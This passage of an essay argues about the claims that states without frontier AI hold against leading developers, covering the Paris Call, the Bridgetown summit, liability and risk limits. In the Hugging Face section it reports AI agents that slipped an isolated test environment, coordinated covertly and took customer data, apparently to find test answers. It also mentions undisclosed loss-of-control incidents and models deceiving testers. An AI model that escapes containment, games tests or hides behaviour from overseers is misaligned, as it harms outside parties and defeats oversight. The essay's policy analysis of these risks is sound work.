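An American or Chinese official might concede all of this but say that countries like Norway impose little risk only because they cannot build frontier AI. On this view, they would race too if they could, so they have no right to object.

The charge bears on the complaint itself, because anyone who complains appeals to a rule and has to accept that rule in their own case. A government that would start a fast programme as soon as it had the chips does not really believe that states must not race. It objects only to someone else winning. It differs from the leading developers only because the industry grew up in California and Hangzhou rather than Oslo, and it is not obvious why that luck should give it a better claim.

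France shows why the charge is tempting. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, it announced €109 billion in infrastructure investment, according to Science|Business. In November 2026 it hosted a declaration on AI safety. Less than a month later, on 3 December, Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026) reported that President Emmanuel Macron wanted more public and private money for AI so that Europe could keep up with the United States and China. The same day, Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026) described a pledge by Mistral, Airbus, BMW and others to speed up AI and "win the AI race". The French presidency had also just announced a European public-private initiative for research into "sovereign" AI, according to Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026).

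But a risk that someone would have imposed, and did not, exposes nobody. Suppose the homeowner under the flight path always wanted to be a pilot but failed the eye test. Her ambition does not endanger the pilots or strengthen her roof. r(H→A) is still zero, and if a plane comes through the ceiling, she has lost the same security as a neighbour who hates flying. It does not matter that only luck kept her from flying, just as a man who would have stolen a bicycle if he had found one unlocked can still demand his own back from a thief.

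The charge is also wrong about which rule such a state would accept. In the example of the two programmes, a race raised the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2.0% to 7.8%. If a catastrophe is counted as a loss of 100 units, the race gave every state exposed to it an added expected loss of 5.8 units. Suppose the 193 members of the United Nations had to choose a rule before any of them knew which two would be the leading developers. If the chances were equal, each would have a 2 in 193 chance of being one of them. A state would gain on average from a rule that permits racing only if being a leader in the race were worth more than 5.8 × 193 / 2, or about 560 units, which is over five times the loss from the catastrophe. So a government could know that it would race if it led, and still sincerely prefer a rule against racing, because it would almost certainly not lead.

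No one can prove what a country would do with laboratories it has never had, but the record on nuclear weapons gives some reason to doubt that every state keeps whatever dangerous power it can get. South Africa, which signed the Call, built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Kazakhstan, another signatory, inherited more than 1,400 Soviet warheads and had returned them all to Russia by 1995. Both governments had selfish reasons for giving up their weapons, and Kazakhstan never had the codes to fire its warheads, but neither state kept them. A leading developer that relied on guesses about what other states would do would also be judging the character of its own victims, and could answer anyone's complaint the same way.

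The charge still has some force against a state that blames others, but not against one that asks for protection. Cohen's replies affect a critic's right to condemn conduct, not whether the conduct is wrong. If Macron called the American AI race wicked, an American could reasonably point to his own speeches, but those speeches would be irrelevant to a request for safety tests on the models that endanger French people. The speeches also show less than they seem to, because a government can spend heavily on AI without trading safety for speed, and want others to be careful too.

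To the extent that France acts on its ambitions, we don't need a hypothetical to assess its complaint. If European money pushes American companies to cut their testing, France is already imposing a risk, and that counts against its complaint. Much more would count against it if Mistral reached the frontier.

### Inability and restraint

Norway could probably pay for a frontier laboratory and Moldova could not, but this makes no difference on Fletcher's comparison, since neither country has one with which to endanger the United States. Similarly, a homeowner's claim does not depend on whether the homeowner could afford a plane.

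Restraint answers the suspicion that a state only envies the leaders. If a state gives up something valuable to keep others safe, they may also owe it something in return, such as a share of the benefits of AI. Countries that could have built a bomb accepted an exchange of this sort under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

A state has shown restraint over frontier AI only if it could have built it, would have gained by doing so, and declined at least partly because of the danger. It is hard to find a state that meets all three conditions. A country may have no laboratory simply because its investors preferred oil, fish or property. It is doubtful that even Norway could build frontier AI, because it would need American chips and so American permission. Stubb said at the launch that countries could compete over AI, cooperate or withdraw, and that cooperating was right, but Finland has not yet had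 to give up a frontier programme to follow that policy.

Even where a state has shown restraint, any payment for it should come on top of whatever the developers owe to everyone they endanger. If only states that could have joined the race received something for staying out, Norway might do well and Moldova would get nothing, though both face the same danger. The technology-sharing bargain had this fault.

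### The Paris Call

Macron hosted a second appeal on 9 November 2026, and this time the signatories included AI companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states that signed that day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had joined by the next day, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions.

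The signatories agreed to build a common framework for testing frontier models and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks and to install mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. The signatories also promised to work on shared incident reporting and early warning, and governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

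Governments "recognize the need" for laws that clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders". In doing so they accept the principle that a foreign victim may have a claim, but they do not create one. They add that such laws should give AI companies legal certainty for their economic development. Responsibility is to depend on each actor's role in the AI "ecosystem", which would cover suppliers as well as laboratories, to different degrees.

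Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained about the declaration's lack of enforcement. The declaration also contains no shared limit on risk. The signatories could enforce its principles by making them a condition of access to their markets. A company that refused outside evaluation could then not sell its models in Canada, Japan or France. Governments of countries that don't develop frontier AI can do this without anyone's consent, but only 22% of the provisions on general-purpose AI that Schwab and colleagues found in 20 jurisdictions were in binding law. Kenya and Nigeria, which have smaller markets, are drafting some of the most demanding duties for providers.

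Schwab and colleagues describe two views of how much a market condition could achieve. Christoph argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the documents that go with it. Writing a second set of risk assessments costs little compared with training a model, so a strict country may get better paperwork but the same model. Iradukunda stresses that the safety measures in the European Union's code of practice apply to the model itself. Because building a different model for each market would be costly, companies that sign the code have reason to follow it everywhere.

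Which of them is right depends on the condition. Requiring a company to file a report in Ottawa does little for Canadians. Barring it from selling in Canada unless it tests every model before using it internally, wherever the laboratory is, would reduce the danger at its source. But even that rule would only influence companies that want to sell in Canada. Canada can keep a model off its market and still be harmed by a pathogen or malicious code that the model helped someone in another country make.

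The United States can also use access to its AI models as leverage. In June 2026 it blocked foreign nationals from using the most advanced ones. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reports that Macron spent part of that month's Group of Seven summit looking for a way round the block through "trusted partners". A government that wants these models so badly is not in a strong position to threaten to refuse them.

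### Have buyers and sellers accepted the risk?

The developers could also cite Macron's efforts in their defence. If European governments ask for access to the most powerful models, and their companies pay for it, perhaps they have accepted the models' dangers.

Someone accepts a risk by buying a product if she knows about the risk and could have avoided it by not buying. An air passenger roughly meets both conditions, since she knows that planes can crash and she could stay at home. The homeowner does not meet the second, because planes fly over her house whether or not she buys a ticket. If she flies to Rome once a year, she accepts the ordinary dangers of that flight, but not the risk that a different plane will fall on her house.

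Buyers of frontier AI are in her position. A French hospital that uses an American model has accepted that the model may misread a scan, but it could not have avoided a catastrophe by using a French model instead. The American block in June came close to testing this. While it lasted, people abroad lost access to the best models but remained exposed to whatever those models, or their successors, might do if they escaped or fell into the wrong hands. Europeans also did not seem to think that being customers obliged them to be content. The Associated Press's *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026) describes them at the same summit as looking for ways to limit American power over AI.

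A state that buys AI systems helps pay for further development, so a large buyer contributes to the danger somewhat as an investor does. The buyer also benefits from its purchases, and under Hansson's rule those benefits count towards showing that the system is to its advantage. A state does not consent to the danger by funding development or by benefiting from it.

States that sell to the AI industry or invest in it have accepted more of the risk. The Netherlands knows roughly what its chipmaking machines are for, earns a great deal from them, and could refuse to license them. The Emirates invested to share in the success of American AI. It would be odd for either government to object to frontier development itself. But taking part in an activity does not mean accepting every way of carrying it out. A merchant who sells explosives to two construction firms can still object if they store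 them in an unlocked shed, and he can object more forcefully if the terms of sale required a lock.

The Dutch government has the power to set such terms. It has used its licences to decide which countries get the machines, and could also ask what safety standards apply to the laboratories that will use the chips. Cutting off sales altogether could backfire if it shifted the lead to a less careful developer, and a small state that defied Washington might suffer serious consequences. Making testing a condition of sale would be less risky. Until the Dutch government tries this, an American official can fairly ask why it demands a precaution from others that it has not required of its own customers.

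## Barbados: the complaint of a state that builds no frontier AI

Barbados has about 280,000 people and no frontier laboratory, and the AI industry would lose little if the island stopped buying its products. On 23 November 2026 the country hosted an AI safety summit with the United Nations in its capital, Bridgetown. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Mia Mottley, when asked at the summit, agreed that a frontier laboratory should have to pay if one of its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) hacked a bank in Barbados. She also agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the laboratory's models in an emergency, and wanted the switch to be "a condition of the sale".

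Carelessness was not part of the question about the bank, so her answer matches Fletcher's verdict on the homeowner under the flight path. A bank in Bridgetown does nothing that could damage a laboratory in San Francisco.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, used the summit to ask member states to start discussing a framework for managing AI risks. It would include common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support for countries that could not implement these alone. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants them to develop it within a year. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, had already described the framework as something countries could use to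 build their own safety institutions, not a treaty or regulation.

The organizers planned no negotiated outcome, but the summit produced a Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Barbados gained a plan for talks and an appeal for investment, but neither limits what laboratories in other countries may do.

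### The break-in at Hugging Face

The bank was hypothetical, but OpenAI's agents did attack Hugging Face in July 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, helped investigate the attack. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated over several days on an unauthorized shared message board. About 700 agents took part, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They were taking a cybersecurity test in an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet, but they got around the controls. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets, apparently looking for the test answers.

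By August, Meta and Anthropic, like OpenAI, had disclosed that their models had hacked other organizations during tests, as the International Bar Association's *AI accountability* notes.

These incidents did limited damage, so they are poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. They are better evidence of who is at risk, because the victims were outsiders who had no part in the tests. They also show that a safety test can itself be dangerous. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had warned of this a year earlier in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). He pointed out that a company has to run a model to test it, so a test before release still exposes people to whatever the model can do.

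Mottley's kill switch would give little protection against an attack of this kind. Her government could use it to shut down a faulty product in its own ministries. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's test environment, and a switch in Bridgetown would not have stopped them. To protect a Barbadian bank from such agents, someone would have to be able to stop them at the laboratory.

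California may be able to force such changes. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the company's practices a public nuisance and wants a court to make it change them and give up the profits. A nuisance claim lets him act against a continuing danger before it causes a disaster. According to Xinhua, Bonta also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

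OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. That does not answer the public, who run no such tests, though it would be a reasonable answer to another laboratory with the same failures. A Barbadian bank could probably sue for its losses in an American court, but the Barbadian government has nothing like Bonta's power over OpenAI.

### Three states and one catastrophe

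Suppose two states, A and B, each run an AI programme with an independent 2% chance of causing a global catastrophe, and a third state, C, runs none. The chance that at least one programme causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.98<sup>2</sup>, or 3.96%, and all three states face it.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total exposure | 3.96% | 3.96% | 3.96% |
| Risk it imposes on each of the others | 2% | 2% | 0 |
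| Exposure if it stopped its own programme | 2% | 2% | 3.96% |

Under the graded rule from the climate case, the complaints of A's and B's governments against each other disappear, but C keeps its full complaint against each of them because it imposes no risk on them in return. If C were Barbados and the catastrophe killed everyone, a 3.96% risk would mean about 11,000 expected deaths there.

The zero in C's column is a slight simplification. Someone in Barbados could use an AI model to help make a weapon, and the Barbadian government has a duty to try to prevent that. But Barbados has only one in 29,000 of the world's people, and the model would have come from another country.

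C also has no programme to stop, so the only way for it to reduce the danger is to persuade A or B.

### If everyone is equally endangered

The equal figures in the first row seem to undermine C's complaint. Fletcher based his test on an equal right to security, and A, B and C are equally insecure, so compensation seems to have no inequality to correct.

But equal exposure cannot defeat a complaint, or the homeowner in the aircraft example would have none. Each pilot faced a hundred times as much danger from the other as the homeowner faced from either pilot, yet only she had a claim when both flew carefully.

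Häggström's opening example also counts against the objection. A taxi driver reaches a bridge that has begun to lift and asks the family in the back whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, including him. If he jumped without asking, the risk to his own life would not answer the parents' complaint. Häggström uses the example for a different purpose, to contrast the driver, who at least asks, with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has asked few if any of the eight billion people his decisions may endanger.

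Another reply relies on the wording of the principle, which requires the greatest security compatible with the same security for everyone, not only equality. A, B and C are equal at a 3.96% risk, but they would also be equal at 1.99% if A and B each halved the risk it creates, or at zero if both stopped. Equal exposure to a needlessly high risk therefore does not satisfy the principle.

This reply is sound, but it needs a limit. Everyone would be safer if nobody drove, flew or built reservoirs, and Fletcher did not want to ban those activities. The principle is plausible only if it requires just the precautions whose benefits justify the burden, which is close to Keating's view of when a risk is worth running. Whether A and B violate it depends on what precautions they could take without much sacrifice. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues thought cost-effective measures would more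 than halve the chance of a catastrophe from an AI race. If that is roughly right, the present danger is well above the level the principle allows.

The reply also has a gap, because it gives everyone the same complaint. People in A miss out on the same extra security as people in C. Suppose, too, that A and B had already taken every precaution worth taking and could not get the risk below 3.96% without giving up AI. They would then satisfy the demand for greatest security, but C would still be like the homeowner beneath a carefully flown plane.

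C's complaint has to rest on where the risk comes from. C's total risk matches A's 3.96%, but about half of A's comes from its own programme, while all of C's comes from other states. C therefore has less security than A against the conduct of others. The homeowner cannot make quite the same argument, since pilots face more danger from one another than she faces from them. But others take security from both her and C, and neither takes any in return. "Equal security" is a misleading summary of that idea, but the objection does not refute the test itself.

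The fact that A's leaders accept the risk is very little evidence that C should, even if they are sincere. A's government might argue that its leaders and their children would die in a catastrophe too, so they would hardly take the risk unless it was worth taking, which would be a fair point if everyone stood to gain equally. But suppose each person would lose 100 units in a catastrophe, and AI brings each person in A 10 units of benefit but each person in C only 1. At a risk of 3.96%, the expected loss is 3.96 units each, which leaves a person in A with an expected net gain of 6.04 units and a person in C with an expected net loss of 2.96.

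### What A and B can settle between themselves

Suppose A and B sign a treaty in which each accepts the 2% risk the other imposes and gives up any claim over it. The treaty settles any remaining claims between them, but C's complaint still stands, because a party can waive only what others owe it. If two pilots agree not to sue each other, the homeowner can still sue them both.

International law has the same rule. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a third state without its consent. Under the International Law Commission's rules on state responsibility, a state's consent to an act likewise removes the wrong only towards that state.

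A deal between the leading developers may help or harm everyone else. If A and B agree to cut the risk from each programme to 1%, C's exposure falls to 1.99%, and C has less to complain about. If they instead agree to relax their safety rules and each programme's risk rises to 5%, C's exposure rises to 9.75%. The "minimum guardrails" that the American and Chinese presidents agreed on in Shenzhen could be good for Barbados, but Barbados had no say in what they should cover.

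If A and B cannot consent for C, the question is whose consent would be enough. Häggström considers the medical rule that a doctor needs each patient's informed consent. Applied to frontier AI, it would give each of eight billion people the veto that Hansson warned would end in stalemate. Häggström also cites Hansson's view that anything weaker should not be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström concludes that the medical rule does not suit technology on this scale, but he still thinks the companies need collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. When he wrote in August 2025, he thought neither condition was met.

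That proposal would do more for Americans than for Barbadians. Even a well-informed American election could authorize a risk only to the people who voted in it, and most of those at risk live elsewhere. In a world referendum, Barbadians would have about one vote in 29,000. If the referendum approved frontier AI by 60% to 40%, a Barbadian who voted no would not have waived anything, but her complaint would be weaker than it is today, because she would have had the same say as everyone else and giving her a veto would have let her overrule billions of people. Her complaint would weaken much less if the 60% received nearly all the benefits.

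### The benefits that reach Barbados

Even if B's racing forced A to race too, that would at most excuse A, and C would still have its right. This is true whether or not C would race if it could. A has better defences that appeal to C's own interests, which is the kind of justification Hansson asks for.

Barbados does benefit from AI. Guterres cited health care, education and hurricane forecasting as examples of what AI can do, and forecasting matters a great deal on an island in the Atlantic storm belt. Future models may also find treatments for the diseases that kill most Barbadians, in which case slower AI development would also cause deaths by delaying those treatments.

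As a rough calculation, suppose a one-year delay in frontier AI would lead to 200 more deaths in Barbados because treatments arrived later. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the delay would be worth it for Barbadians if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.07 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill 100 million people spread evenly over the world, about 3,400 of them would be Barbadian, and the delay would have to lower the chance by nearly 6 percentage points. The benefit defence is therefore quite strong for the smallest events that count as catastrophic, but very weak for extinction.

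It also has to concern benefits that depend on the dangerous part of AI, just as private drivers cannot take credit for ambulances. The AI systems that forecast hurricanes learn from weather records and are not frontier models. The UN's scientific panel on AI made a broader case in a brief published the day before the summit. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel found that countries can benefit by building narrower systems for particular tasks or by adapting open-weight models to local needs. The panel considers the economy-wide productivity gains from frontier models still uncertain.

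This helps C considerably, because anyone who already has a copy of an open model can keep using it even if frontier development stops. C therefore doesn't have to accept the present race in order to have AI. At the summit, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that AI was in some ways outpacing safety but that its spread in the Global South needed to speed up. These views are compatible, because governments could slow the training of new frontier models while helping more people use existing ones.

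But the panel's alternative still depends partly on the frontier. The best open model is only a few months behind the best closed ones, and it comes from China, one of the two leading developers. A country that relies on open models therefore benefits from the race a little later than others do. The panel also said that countries that take this route can "sidestep many AI risks". They can avoid the risks of depending on a foreign supplier or using a badly adapted system, but they remain exposed to an engineered pathogen or an AI system that escapes from a laboratory abroad.

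The benefits are also very uneven. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but GDN Online reports that adoption lags in developing countries. Guterres said in July that a third of humanity is still offline (UN News, 2026). Those people face the whole risk and get almost none of the direct benefit. Barbados is better off, since the World Bank classifies it as a high-income country. But AI products may still be worse there, since the UN panel found that AI models perform less well, and can be less safe, in many languages, including Caribbean creoles.

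### Buying the product

Barbados has even less control over the danger than the French hospital that buys an American model. If every ministry and household on the island cancelled its AI subscription, the risk would still be 3.96%. This weakens an argument A might make, that C has accepted the danger by using AI.

The idea that customers pay for the race has more merit. If every Barbadian spent $20 a month on AI, the total would be about $67 million a year, too little to make a visible difference to the industry. But, as with a single city's emissions, it is fairer to consider what would happen if everyone did the same. If all 8.2 billion people spent $20 a month, the industry would take in nearly $2 trillion a year, enough to pay for a great deal of frontier research.

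Users therefore contribute something, but only by paying for a service, and the company decides whether to spend the money on a faster model or a safer one. A customer in that position is right to insist on conditions of sale, as Mottley does. If a buyer asks for safeguards and is refused, it has accepted the risk even less than a buyer who never asked.

### A careful leader

Dario Amodei and Sam Altman spoke at the United Nations in September 2026. According to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), Amodei said that badly managed AI could endanger humanity, and Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI." A listener from Barbados might wonder why they were building it. One answer is that somebody will build it anyway, and everyone is safer if the most careful developer leads.

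In some circumstances this would be a complete answer. Suppose B would impose a 4% risk on C if it developed AI alone. If A takes the lead, it adds a 1% risk, but it also sets higher safety standards and relieves the pressure on B, so the risk from B falls to 1.5%. The total risk to C is then 1 − 0.99 × 0.985, or about 2.5%. Because A's programme makes C safer, C has no good reason to want it to end.

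C should ask for evidence before believing this, because B can make the same argument with the names reversed. Both could be right only if each programme made the other so much safer that having two was less dangerous than having one. That is possible, but an AI race tends to make each programme less safe. C also cannot rely on the developers' own account of how careful they are. If Bonta is right that OpenAI disclosed only a third of the incidents it knew about, outsiders have been judging its caution without knowing about the rest.

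Even if A's claim to protect others is true, it justifies only the risk that protection requires. A's good effect on B does not excuse A for skipping its own tests. In the nineteenth century, rival volunteer fire companies in American cities raced each other to burning buildings and sometimes fought in the street. A householder could be glad that the city had fire companies and still object to the race. If A could keep its lead while imposing a risk of 0.5% instead of 1%, C's exposure would fall from 2.5% to 2.0%, and C may complain about the difference.

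### Paying for the harm that money can repair

Fletcher's usual solution is to let the dangerous activity continue and make whoever runs it pay for the damage. This would work for a hacked bank, and a treaty between states does something very similar.

Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches a satellite or rocket must pay for any damage it causes on the ground in another country or to an aircraft in flight, even if the state took every care. If the object hits another state's satellite in orbit, the launching state pays only if it or its people were at fault. This is almost exactly Fletcher's distinction between the homeowner and the other pilot. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union agreed in 1981 to pay C$3 million.

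The convention also makes states liable for private launches from their territory. A similar treaty for AI could require the United States to compensate the bank in Bridgetown even if the laboratory had not been careless. It would then be up to the United States to recover the money from the laboratory. If an American agent attacked a Chinese laboratory that was running its own agents, compensation would still require proof of fault.

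Insurance would make the money available and give laboratories a reason to be careful. The United States already requires licensed rocket-launch companies to insure against damage to other people. If a laboratory's agents had a 1 in 50 chance each year of doing $500 million of damage to outsiders, an insurer would charge at least $10 million a year, and the laboratory could save $5 million a year by halving the risk.

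But insurers price only the claims they expect to pay. No insurer could pay for 100 million deaths, so the premium would leave out most of the cost of a catastrophe, and the laboratory would have no financial reason to prevent the uninsured part. The American law professor Gabriel Weil suggested a partial remedy in 2024. When an accident does limited harm but could have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages for the risk of harm too large to compensate. Suppose an accident does $5 million of damage and had a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a million people. If a court values each life at $10 million, the expected loss from those deaths is $100 million, and the laboratory would pay $105 million in all.

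The extra $100 million is a payment for risk, and Hurd thought tort law could not administer such payments. Her doubt applies here because any estimate of the risk, such as 1 in 100,000, would be largely guesswork. But even a poor estimate may be better than the zero that an ordinary award implies. Part of the money should also go to a fund for other countries, since the bank was not the only party in danger.

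### Limits set beforehand

If nobody could pay compensation after the harm, an upper limit on risk seems the simplest remedy. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of human extinction a person would accept in return for the benefits of AI. He put his own at 2%, reasoning that AI might help humanity survive the many other dangers it faces. Häggström declines to give a figure, but he judges the current risk to be well above 10% and therefore too high.

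He also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, the total chance of disaster would pass 50% at the 35th release. Keeping the total for 35 releases at 2% would require an average risk below 0.06% per release. A useful limit must therefore cover all the laboratories together over a long period. Otherwise each laboratory can stay within its own limit while C's exposure keeps rising.

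Nobody can measure risks of this kind to a hundredth of a percentage point. Häggström wants developers to have to prove before deployment that the risk is small, but he doubts that their present tests can do this. No test can cover every situation a model will meet, and a capable model may deceive its testers. A rule about conduct would be easier to enforce, because inspectors can check whether a test environment is connected to the internet, whether someone is monitoring the agents, and whether staff can shut them down. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on similar prohibitions for the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI.

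### A share of the benefits

Giving C a larger share of the gains would meet part of its complaint. In the example where AI brings 10 units to each person in A and 1 unit to each person in C, an extra 3 units for each person in C would leave them slightly ahead even at a risk of 3.96%.

That is possible if C is one small island, but not if it stands for every country outside the United States and China. Those two countries have about 1.75 billion people, and the rest of the world has about 6.4 billion. On the same invented figures, dividing all the gains equally would give everyone about 2.9 units, which is less than the 3.96 each person expects to lose, so no scheme for sharing benefits could make that risk acceptable to everyone. If the developers first reduced the total risk to 2%, they could give everyone elsewhere the 1 extra unit needed to break even. That would take 3.7 units from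 each of their own people and still leave each of them 4.3 ahead. The developers therefore have to both reduce the risk and share the benefits, and the safer their programmes are, the less they need to share.

Current proposals are much smaller. In February 2026 Guterres called for a $3 billion global fund to help developing countries use AI, a sum he described as less than 1% of one technology company's yearly revenue, according to UN Geneva (2026). That would be 47 cents for each person outside the United States and China. Participants in Bridgetown proposed shared regional pools of processors. In its summary of the summit, the Finnish transport and communications ministry also stressed distributing benefits more evenly, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

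These projects are worthwhile. Help with defence may be the most valuable part, since, as Gill pointed out, high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have only six. But giving computing power to the Caribbean does not make a laboratory in California safer, and it would be a mistake for governments to accept it in place of limits on the danger.

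### A voice, and the demand to stop

Mottley's complaint at the summit was partly about procedure. She said that small states often have no chance to contribute to "the rules that affect them". In support, Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, had never before taken part in any discussion of AI.

When compensation is impossible, a say in the rules matters more than usual, because it may be the only thing a state can receive before a disaster destroys it. Even without a veto, C could have a right to prompt reports of serious incidents, a role in choosing the outside evaluators, and a vote on how much danger is acceptable. The reports should come first, since a government that learns of only a third of the incidents cannot vote sensibly on the danger. These rights would achieve little if A and B could ignore the outcome, as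 they could under a framework that is neither a treaty nor regulation.

C may also ask A and B to stop. Since no payment could make up for a catastrophe, the only remaining reason to refuse under Fletcher's theory is society's interest in AI. That interest is real, and other non-developers share it. A country with a heavy burden of disease and little access to doctors may want new medical models far more than Barbados does, and it has as much right to be heard.

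C therefore has a better case for a conditional halt than for a permanent one. It can demand that A and B build nothing more dangerous until they can show, to evaluators they did not choose alone, that they can control it. This would delay better medicine for the other non-developers somewhat, but would not rule it out. Guterres asked for much the same at the end of the summit, saying that AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". Neither Washington nor Beijing has agreed to be bound by such a condition.
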